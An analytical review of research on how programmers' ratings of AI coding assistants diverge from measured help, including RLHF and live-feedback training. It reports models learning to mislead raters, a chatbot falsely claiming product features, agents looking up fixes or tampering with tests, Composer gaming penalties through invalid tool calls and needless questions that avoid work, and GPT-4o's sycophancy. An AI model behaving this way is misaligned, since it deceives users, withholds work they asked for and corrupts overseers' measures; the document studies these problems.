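The 17 tasks included algorithm puzzles, changes to existing code and data problems. In one data problem, participants saw two tables and had to work out how to turn the first into the second. As in ordinary use, the model had no access to a description of the task unless the participant typed it in. No model could solve every task alone, so participants couldn't solve them all just by accepting its suggestions.

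The experiment had two measures of performance:

- tasks completed, meaning those where the participant's code passed a set of hidden tests
- time to success, meaning how many seconds a completed task took

It had three measures of preference:

- the acceptance rate, which is the share of autocomplete suggestions that participants accepted
- the share of chat replies from which they copied code
- a rating of the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10, given at the end

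### Faster work without a matching preference

Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The table compares the three models that came in both autocomplete and chat forms, and its times and ratings combine the two.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
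| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

GPT-3.5 came first of the three models on every measure of performance and preference. People worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but they accepted fewer of the 34b model's suggestions, copied less of its code and rated it less helpful.

GPT-4o, which participants used only through chat, got the highest rating, 6.9, compared with 6.3 for the chat version of GPT-3.5. But it saved 60 seconds per task, and its users were not clearly faster or slower than those who chatted with GPT-3.5.

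People also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although those using the same model performed about equally well with either. The difference in ratings is too large to attribute to chance, so it is some of the experiment's better evidence that how helpful an assistant seems can differ from how much it measurably helps.

Benchmark scores ranked the models in roughly the right order but poorly predicted how much time each would save. Of the two CodeLlama chat models, the 34b version scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7b version, and its users finished tasks 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, and that difference may be due to chance.

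No model led people to complete clearly more tasks. Participants averaged only 3.6 tasks each, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

### Why people disliked a model that helped them

Participants' comments suggest that CodeLlama-34b irritated them in ways that didn't slow them down much. Of those who used it for autocomplete and suggested how to improve it, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. It sometimes suggested code in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two, but Mozannar and colleagues found that the delay didn't significantly affect performance.

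The frustration scores fit this explanation. On a 20-point scale, people using CodeLlama-34b for autocomplete averaged 13.5, the highest of any group, while those without AI averaged 9.6.

Programmers can ignore a bad suggestion in a moment, but fixing one they have accepted can take minutes. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order of the task completion times better than the acceptance rates do. CodeLlama-34b may therefore have made many useless suggestions that were easy to ignore and a few good ones that saved time.

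Participants were also 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested as one that appeared by itself. Among requested suggestions, they seemed to prefer CodeLlama-34b to CodeLlama-7b, the reverse of the overall order.

### Too few models to measure a correlation

Mozannar and colleagues concluded that preferences don't correlate with performance, but this depends heavily on which of the two CodeLlama models had the higher acceptance rate. Across the three models in the table, the correlation between time saved and acceptance rate is about 0.26. If the two CodeLlama models swapped acceptance rates, it would be 0.88. The difference between those two rates could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in copying. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that preferences reliably indicate which assistant helps more, but it doesn't show that people generally prefer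 the worse one.

The groups were also small, with about 25 to 35 people for each model. Mozannar and colleagues had hoped for 50, and combined the autocomplete and chat groups because they recruited fewer. They added the GPT-4o group later, without random assignment, so its participants may have differed from the others.

About 80% of participants were students, and the tasks took six minutes on average. A professional who has to maintain code for years might judge an assistant differently. The models are also long out of date, and none of them could do a day's work on its own, as agents in late 2026 can.

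In much of the data collection for training, one person sees two answers side by side, but no participant in this experiment tried more than one model. People may be better at ranking two assistants when they can compare them directly.

### The acceptance rate as a measure of help

Companies were already using acceptance rates to judge coding assistants when Mozannar and colleagues ran their experiment. The main evidence for this practice came from a GitHub study, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), which matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users with records of their usage. The survey asked how much people agreed with statements such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

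The acceptance rate correlated more strongly with this score than any other usage measure Ziegler and colleagues tried, but the correlation was still weak. At 0.24, it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. They recommended the acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and said that finer questions needed other methods. The acceptance rate also varied with the programming language and the time of day, so it can change when the model hasn't.

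Product teams like this measure because the software records it automatically for every user, whereas timing people's work requires an experiment. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Meta reported that programmers accepted 22% of suggestions from its CodeCompose assistant. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), which describes a company's introduction of AI coding tools, treats a steady acceptance rate of 35–38% as a sign of stable code quality.

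But Ziegler and colleagues had linked acceptance to how productive people felt, not to how much they got done or how good their code was. If feelings of productivity are unreliable, a measure chosen because it matches them may be unreliable too. A steady acceptance rate could also mean that suggestions were getting worse and programmers had become less careful about checking them.

Ziegler and colleagues found that the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after a short time predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance did. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, that share was a better guide than acceptance to which model made people faster. A company choosing the measure that best matched how productive its users felt could therefore have rejected the more informative one. The comparison is loose, though, because the first study compared users and the second compared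 models.

### Later tests with coding agents

More recent studies have compared assistants that differ much more in what they can do. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students spend 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with a coding agent, OpenHands, on the same type of task. The students solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent.

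The students weren't clearly more satisfied with the agent, and many said they would rather keep using Copilot. They recognised some of the agent's advantages, including that it took less mental effort and let them do things they couldn't do before. But many found its work harder to understand, and one complained that it had created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each.

The students also reasonably saw no clear difference in speed between the tools. Correct solutions took an average of 25 minutes with Copilot and 28 with the agent, although the agent needed the student's attention for only 12.5 minutes. So their preference for Copilot doesn't mean they misjudged how long the work took. They were also choosing between a tool they used every week and one they had just started using.

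*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement between preference and performance. The researchers randomly assigned 54 students to build a web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster, met more of the requirements and rated their assistant as more helpful. Students in both groups generally preferred the agent for future work. This was an easy test of preference, though, because the researchers had deliberately restricted the chatbot.

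The agent's users did worse on questions about how their own code worked. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, although they had started with more complete code. Balepur and colleagues found that students' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their test results, so they had some idea of what they were giving up. If a company trained a model on their preferences, the training signal would be accurate about finishing the first task but misleading about whether people could work on the code later.

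Developers can be satisfied with an assistant even when they believe it saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about Copilot. About 86% were satisfied, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34. Both are self-reports, so the survey can't show whether the satisfied developers were faster, but it suggests that satisfaction depends on much more than time saved.

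The largest test used ordinary work instead of assigned tasks. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), about 15,000 people used the coding agent OpenHands, and the researchers randomly varied which model powered it. Users could give the agent up to five stars after each piece of work. Ratings correlated only weakly with whether the session included a push, which uploads code to a shared project (correlation 0.12), or a commit, which saves a version of the code (0.10).

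The ratings looked more informative when the researchers averaged them by model. Users rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, and sessions with GPT-5 had 16% fewer pushes. GPT-5 was ahead on six of the seven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compared, so the ratings matched what users did but not the benchmarks. Averaging removes much of the random error in individual ratings, but not a bias that most users share, such as a dislike of slow replies. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and someone can push (upload) code even if the agent didn't save them time.

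People's preferences partly reflect whether code works. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models and found that whether code was correct and whether it followed the user's other instructions together predicted human preference much better than either did alone. A single swap in the ranking matters far less with 31 models than it did with three. But the study compared preferences with test scores, not with how quickly people worked.

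Evidence from 2026 also leaves it unclear how well benchmark scores predict how much a model helps. In June, a US government order made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a software benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* followed 297 of these developers. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8, a difference that may be due to chance.

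METR's fixed-task pilot, by contrast, found that people worked much faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.8, and METR's research task may have been harder than the work developers usually give to agents. A better model can add little to developers' usual work if an older one can already do most of it.

The pull-request measure could also have missed a real improvement. More than 90% of the developers' pull requests were already successful before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample of 2,019, the person who proposed the change had also approved it in 95% of cases. Like the acceptance rate, the measure mostly records whether developers were willing to keep the code. It doesn't measure how long they would have needed to write it with another model.

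## Experiments on training models with human approval

When a company trains a model on people's choices, the model learns to produce more of whatever made people choose one answer over another. Part of that is real help, and part may be a mistaken impression of help. To separate the two, write the felt helpfulness of an answer, F, as its true help, H, plus an error, B:

F = H + B

All three use the same scale, such as minutes saved, and B is positive when an answer seems more helpful than it is.

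As with a user who overrates two assistants equally, an error that is the same for every answer cancels in a comparison:

F₁ − F₂ = (H₁ + B) − (H₂ + B) = H₁ − H₂

If the overestimate in METR's first trial was the same for every answer, it would do no harm in training. But if the error varies, an answer can win because people overestimate its helpfulness more than that of the alternatives. The error probably varies, since the programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment didn't consistently prefer the models that made them faster.

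### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a request and someone picks the one that seems most helpful. H and B vary independently from answer to answer, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σH² or σB². The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The gain in F is therefore 1.766 × √(σH² + σB²), and it divides between help and error in proportion to their variances:

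rise in H = 1.766 × σH² ÷ √(σH² + σB²)

rise in B = 1.766 × σB² ÷ √(σH² + σB²)

| Variance of H | Variance of B | Rise in F | Rise in H | Rise in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

Someone who saw only F would think the selection worked best in the last row, where it added the least help.

H still rises in every row, so choosing by felt helpfulness beats choosing at random. It can make answers worse only if the error tends to be larger for answers that help less. If the variances are again 1 and 4 but H and B have a correlation of −0.6, F rises by 2.85 while H falls by 0.22. This could happen if people find confident wrong answers more appealing than cautious right ones.

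The example also assumes that people always pick the answer with the highest F and that the model stays the same. In real training, a reward model scores answers in place of people and adds its own errors, and the language model changes to produce more high-scoring answers. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If H and B are independent and normal, the gain is still split between them in proportion to their variances, and a weaker penalty increases both parts. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, more of the gain goes to B.

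Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply similar mathematics to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on human approval. To a first approximation, this training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user score higher, on average, than answers that don't. In their computational experiments, such differences in score were common, and the model's behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried.

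They also work out the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing. But developers can only penalise errors they know about, and nobody knows every reason an answer might seem more helpful than it is.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval would lead people to accept more of its mistakes. They used two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

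In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithm puzzle. The researchers knew which answers were right. People without a time limit had already worked out the answers to the questions, and the puzzles had an average of 34 tests each that a correct program had to pass.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated human raters with a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple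 tests of their own.

Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

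Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved more of them.

| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

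The last row counts only questions and puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper's abstract gives two of these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases.

Raters stayed careful after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on answers both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Those programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs were good at passing. On one puzzle, the trained model's program passed every test a rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58%, but raters easily found its mistake.

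In the equation, F rose while H hardly changed, so nearly all the gain in F came from B. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, correctness improved and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### Problems with the experiment

The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward convincing arguments but couldn't check them. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model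 learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then re-ran one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward model, using a newer model, full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Chandna and colleagues blame the original result entirely on the missing text, but one of their checks casts doubt on this. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model, or the instruction to reason step by step, must therefore also have made some difference. They didn't repeat the human study, so it is unclear whether people would have accepted more of the retrained model's mistakes.

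Wen and colleagues responded in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that common training software also shortens long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check every claim against a long article. This is a reasonable way to imitate hurried raters, but according to the critics, the original paper didn't mention either limitation and presented the set-up as standard practice.

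The programming result holds up better. The training software cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. However, the model was trained on two easy tests rather than human approval, so the result is as much a warning about weak automatic tests as about human judgement.

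Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. (The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025.) But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiments show how strong the incentive is in ordinary training with paid raters, and their doubt seems justified for the question-answering task.

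### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

One possible remedy is to let people see an answer's results before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort their prediction. A shop's chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has a feature, if the customer rates the service before taking the television home.

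Their method, hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A language model plays a customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A simulator, also a language model, shows the customer the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence what it reports.
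4. The customer compares two such visits and chooses the more satisfying one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices.

Training on immediate feedback skips step 3.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much raters can miss by seeing only some of the consequences. Suppose an answer brings some benefit at each later step, between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If raters see N steps, the unseen steps can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

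γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. If raters correctly value what they see, showing them enough of the consequences can therefore bring their choices as close as desired to those of someone who saw everything.

Liang and colleagues measured true help by scoring what the customer bought. A product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

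In one simulated test of a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true help averaged −0.71. For the version trained with hindsight, satisfaction averaged 0.41 and true help 0.18. True help fell steadily during training on immediate feedback. This matches the example in which H and B have a negative correlation, because customers liked the answers that misled them.

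The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the chatbots, which answered questions with replies generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, rated the service again, and could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
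|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True help | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave much better advice. This is clearer evidence of a gap between how helpful a chatbot seems and how much it helps than Wen and colleagues' question-answering results, because the chatbot had the facts it needed to answer truthfully.

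It is still an artificial case. Participants had an invented requirement, spent no money of their own and couldn't look up the product elsewhere. The preference data also came from a language model instead of people, although its choices matched the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The chatbots were small models, and a stronger one might have misstated the facts less often, or more convincingly.

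### Why hindsight may not correct estimates of time saved

The developers in METR's first trial were still far too optimistic about how much AI had helped after they finished their tasks. Seeing the outcome helped the shoppers because it showed them whether the television had the 8K resolution they cared about. But a developer who finishes a bug fix still doesn't know how long it would have taken without AI. Liang and colleagues' mathematical result doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that people correctly value the consequences they see.

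One of the paper's examples shows how a missing comparison can mislead a shopper. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer would learn only that the purchase met the requirement, and so would have no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which raters get full information about the products, which would expose the omission. To judge time saved, raters would need to know how long the task takes without AI.

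A simulator could estimate that time, but the result would be another guess, like the estimates METR got from a language model for its staff's sessions. Hindsight seems more promising for consequences that developers can observe, such as whether a bug comes back a month later.

Keeping the simulator independent of the assistant would also be harder. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes, but the effects of a bug fix depend on the assistant's code, so the simulator has to read that code. If the simulator overrates a certain style of code, training will favour that style, replacing the human mistake with the simulator's.

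### Rewarding the results of collaboration

Developers can also reward a model for what a person and an assistant achieve together. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated users. For each possible reply, a language model playing the user continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward combined task success, a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write, and another model's score for how engaging the conversation was.

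A reward that looks ahead in this way can favour a clarifying question over an immediate answer. In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words but left out some details. A model that scored replies on immediate helpfulness gave the higher score to a complete program based on wrong assumptions. The reward that looked ahead was higher for a reply that asked about the missing details.

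Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original and were 17.6% more satisfied. Instructing the original model to ask more questions made people about 6% slower, apparently because many of its questions were unnecessary.

So people can find an assistant more helpful and also work faster with it. But participants rated the quality of their own documents, so the study has no independent evidence that the documents were better. Everyone also had to complete at least eight turns of conversation, which limited how much time a good assistant could save.

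In a smaller study, how helpful a model seemed changed without a similar change in its efficiency. *CollabBench* (2026) tested three versions of a model with 15 people on cooperative tasks. Two had been trained to collaborate, one of them with an added reward for its emotional effect on people. Both trained versions needed fewer steps than the original, and the emotional reward made little difference to the number of steps. But people rated the version with that reward as clearly more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, and described the other trained version as efficient but cold. Warmth may be worth having for its own sake, but a developer who uses the helpfulness rating to measure efficiency will mistake some of that warmth for efficiency.

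Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant without human ratings. They trained it to continue human-written programs only as far as another model could predict the text. The assistant would then write routine code but stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often than those of a standard assistant. They also deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. The drop in deletions is the most informative result, because deleting accepted code is a sign that a suggestion only looked useful. The main evidence that the assistant improved performance comes from simulated programmers, so the experiment doesn't show that it saved real people time.

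How much of an agent's code survives into the accepted version of a change can also serve as a training signal. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes two versions of a model that scores an agent's work. One learned to predict whether a project accepted the change, and the other learned to predict how much of the code survived. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.58 and the second 0.69. The researchers tested each version on the outcome it had learned to predict, so the scores show only that survival was easier to predict. They don't show that survival is a better measure of help, and code can also survive because nobody checked it carefully.

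Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ellis and colleagues trained a model on the time real people saved. Cost is a likely reason. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated comparisons to train each chatbot, whereas METR's first trial, with paid professionals, timed only 246 tasks. Most training methods also need a separate score for each answer, and a trial gives only an average effect.

### Automatic tests for training coding models

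Developers have moved much of the training of coding models away from human approval. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding environments are the main way to train models like Composer, which Cursor makes for its editor. Alibaba's Qwen Team reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that tests are widely regarded as the most reliable reward for this kind of coding task. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a method that uses only the results of running the code, without a reward model.

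The Qwen Team builds its tasks from changes that software projects have already accepted. Its software separates each change into the fix and its tests, then restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. During training, the agent tries to write its own fix and receives a reward if the tests pass.

When a coding model is trained with tests, its reward depends on whether its fix passes them, so a persuasive explanation doesn't raise the reward. The concern about human approval therefore applies much less to this part of its training.

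But tests can also reward code that isn't ready to use, like the agent submissions that passed their tests in METR's earlier check. In the equation, F becomes the test result, and B is whatever makes code pass without solving the user's problem.

Agents can also cheat. The Qwen Team found that some looked up the original fix or tampered with the tests. When it added checks on task quality and on the agents' behaviour, the rate of cheating solutions fell from 28.6% to 0.6% across three versions of a software benchmark, while the rate of honest solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both figures are shares of all tasks, the total success rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at test results would have thought the agent had got worse when it was solving many more tasks honestly.

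Better tests would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't measure how much time a programmer saves. An agent could pass every test with code that takes hours to review. A fix that saved someone a day would also earn the same reward as one they could have written in five minutes.

Many requests also have no suitable test. The Qwen Team uses AI judges with written criteria to assess how web pages look and behave, and uses feedback from users for some real-world tasks. It calls users "the most faithful verifiers" and argues that their judgements reflect how useful the result was. That is plausible when users report that a program doesn't do what they asked for, but much less certain when they report how much time the assistant saved.

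## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on live user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was too flattering. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company suspected that these ratings contributed to the flattery but never showed that they did.

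### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score used to train ChatGPT's models combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

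The update did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of requests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who try out each model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, and it decided to trust the users' reaction.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the model's flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times, 2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

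### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, the company gave a more cautious "early assessment" that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the shift larger. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

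OpenAI could have tested this by training the same model again without the ratings and comparing the two. Neither account mentions such a test or gives figures for how sycophantic the model was or how strongly users preferred it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report a firmer conclusion within OpenAI, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

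They also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was already sycophantic. OpenAI chose that version to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. If it was already too flattering, the reward signal added in April can't have been the only cause of the sycophancy. Ratings could still have contributed earlier, since OpenAI's first account describes them as a normal part of training its models.

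The accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Either way, OpenAI's own testers had raised doubts, and the company released the model because the user trial looked good.

### Why the user trial looked good

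OpenAI's user trials record thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use ChatGPT. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so a good trial result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. The training reward and the trial both measured how helpful the answers felt, so OpenAI couldn't tell from either whether the answers had become more helpful or more flattering. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the misleading result without resolving this.

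Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were more likely to come back daily to the new version. But people may return to a chatbot because it praises them, so flattery could raise this figure too, which would make usage a less independent check than it looks.

The offline tests were independent of user approval, but they didn't check for flattery. A model that flatters users can still pass a maths test by getting the answers right. The update may even have made the model more helpful on some requests while worsening its advice on others. OpenAI didn't publish a measure of how much the answers helped, so nobody outside the company can say how far approval diverged from actual help.

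Users liked the model in the trial and then complained about it, possibly because the people who complained publicly weren't typical of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Flattery is also easier to recognise after seeing the model praise everyone else's ideas, and someone rating a single answer to their own question can't see those other answers.

### How people rated potentially harmful conversations

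Anthropic later looked for a similar problem in conversations with its own chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could weaken someone's judgement or autonomy:

- Claude might confirm a false belief
- the user might leave a moral judgement to Claude
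- the user might let Claude make a personal decision or write a personal message for them

One model filtered out conversations where this was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts the two as agreeing even when one rating is "mild" and the other is "moderate".

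Anthropic estimates that severe risks were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe risks were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and almost absent from those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds than to rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar in every subject area.

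These ratings may have been accurate. Someone who asks for help writing a difficult message may get a good one and be right to be pleased. But the users who chose to leave ratings may have been unusual, and they rated whole conversations without seeing a more careful answer for comparison.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. For example, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or adopted judgements that weren't their own, were rated well below average. Low ratings were to be expected, because Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases from the user's regret, though they also resemble the benefit of hindsight that Liang and colleagues found with shoppers.

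Users who had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship, still rated their conversations more favourably than average. Acting on bad advice won't lead people to lower their rating if they never find out that the advice was bad.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers had the same bias as user ratings. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of harmful answers much. So a reward model can avoid the bias in raw user ratings, but this one did little to reduce harmful answers. The result is less certain because the model that judged which answers were harmful was inconsistent.

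### Coding tools trained on live use

Coding tools can record what programmers do with the code as well as how they rate it. Cursor trains its Composer model mainly in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it also trains Composer on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and checks it against a set of tests. It can release a new version every five hours.

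In a test with real users, edits made by the updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, or define how long an edit had to stay. The gains are plausible but small, and they don't show how much time anyone saved.

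The training also produced two faults. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to act on a project, such as reading a file. Cursor initially left sessions with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. A good question can save time, as Wu and colleagues found when they trained an assistant to collaborate, but these questions let Composer avoid the work. Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

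Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such faults easier to catch, because faulty work is less likely to satisfy real users who want to get things done than to pass a benchmark. They reason that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is a large assumption, and it failed for GPT-4o. Cursor's own example of the clarifying questions supports the argument only weakly, because the company found that fault by monitoring the rate of edits.

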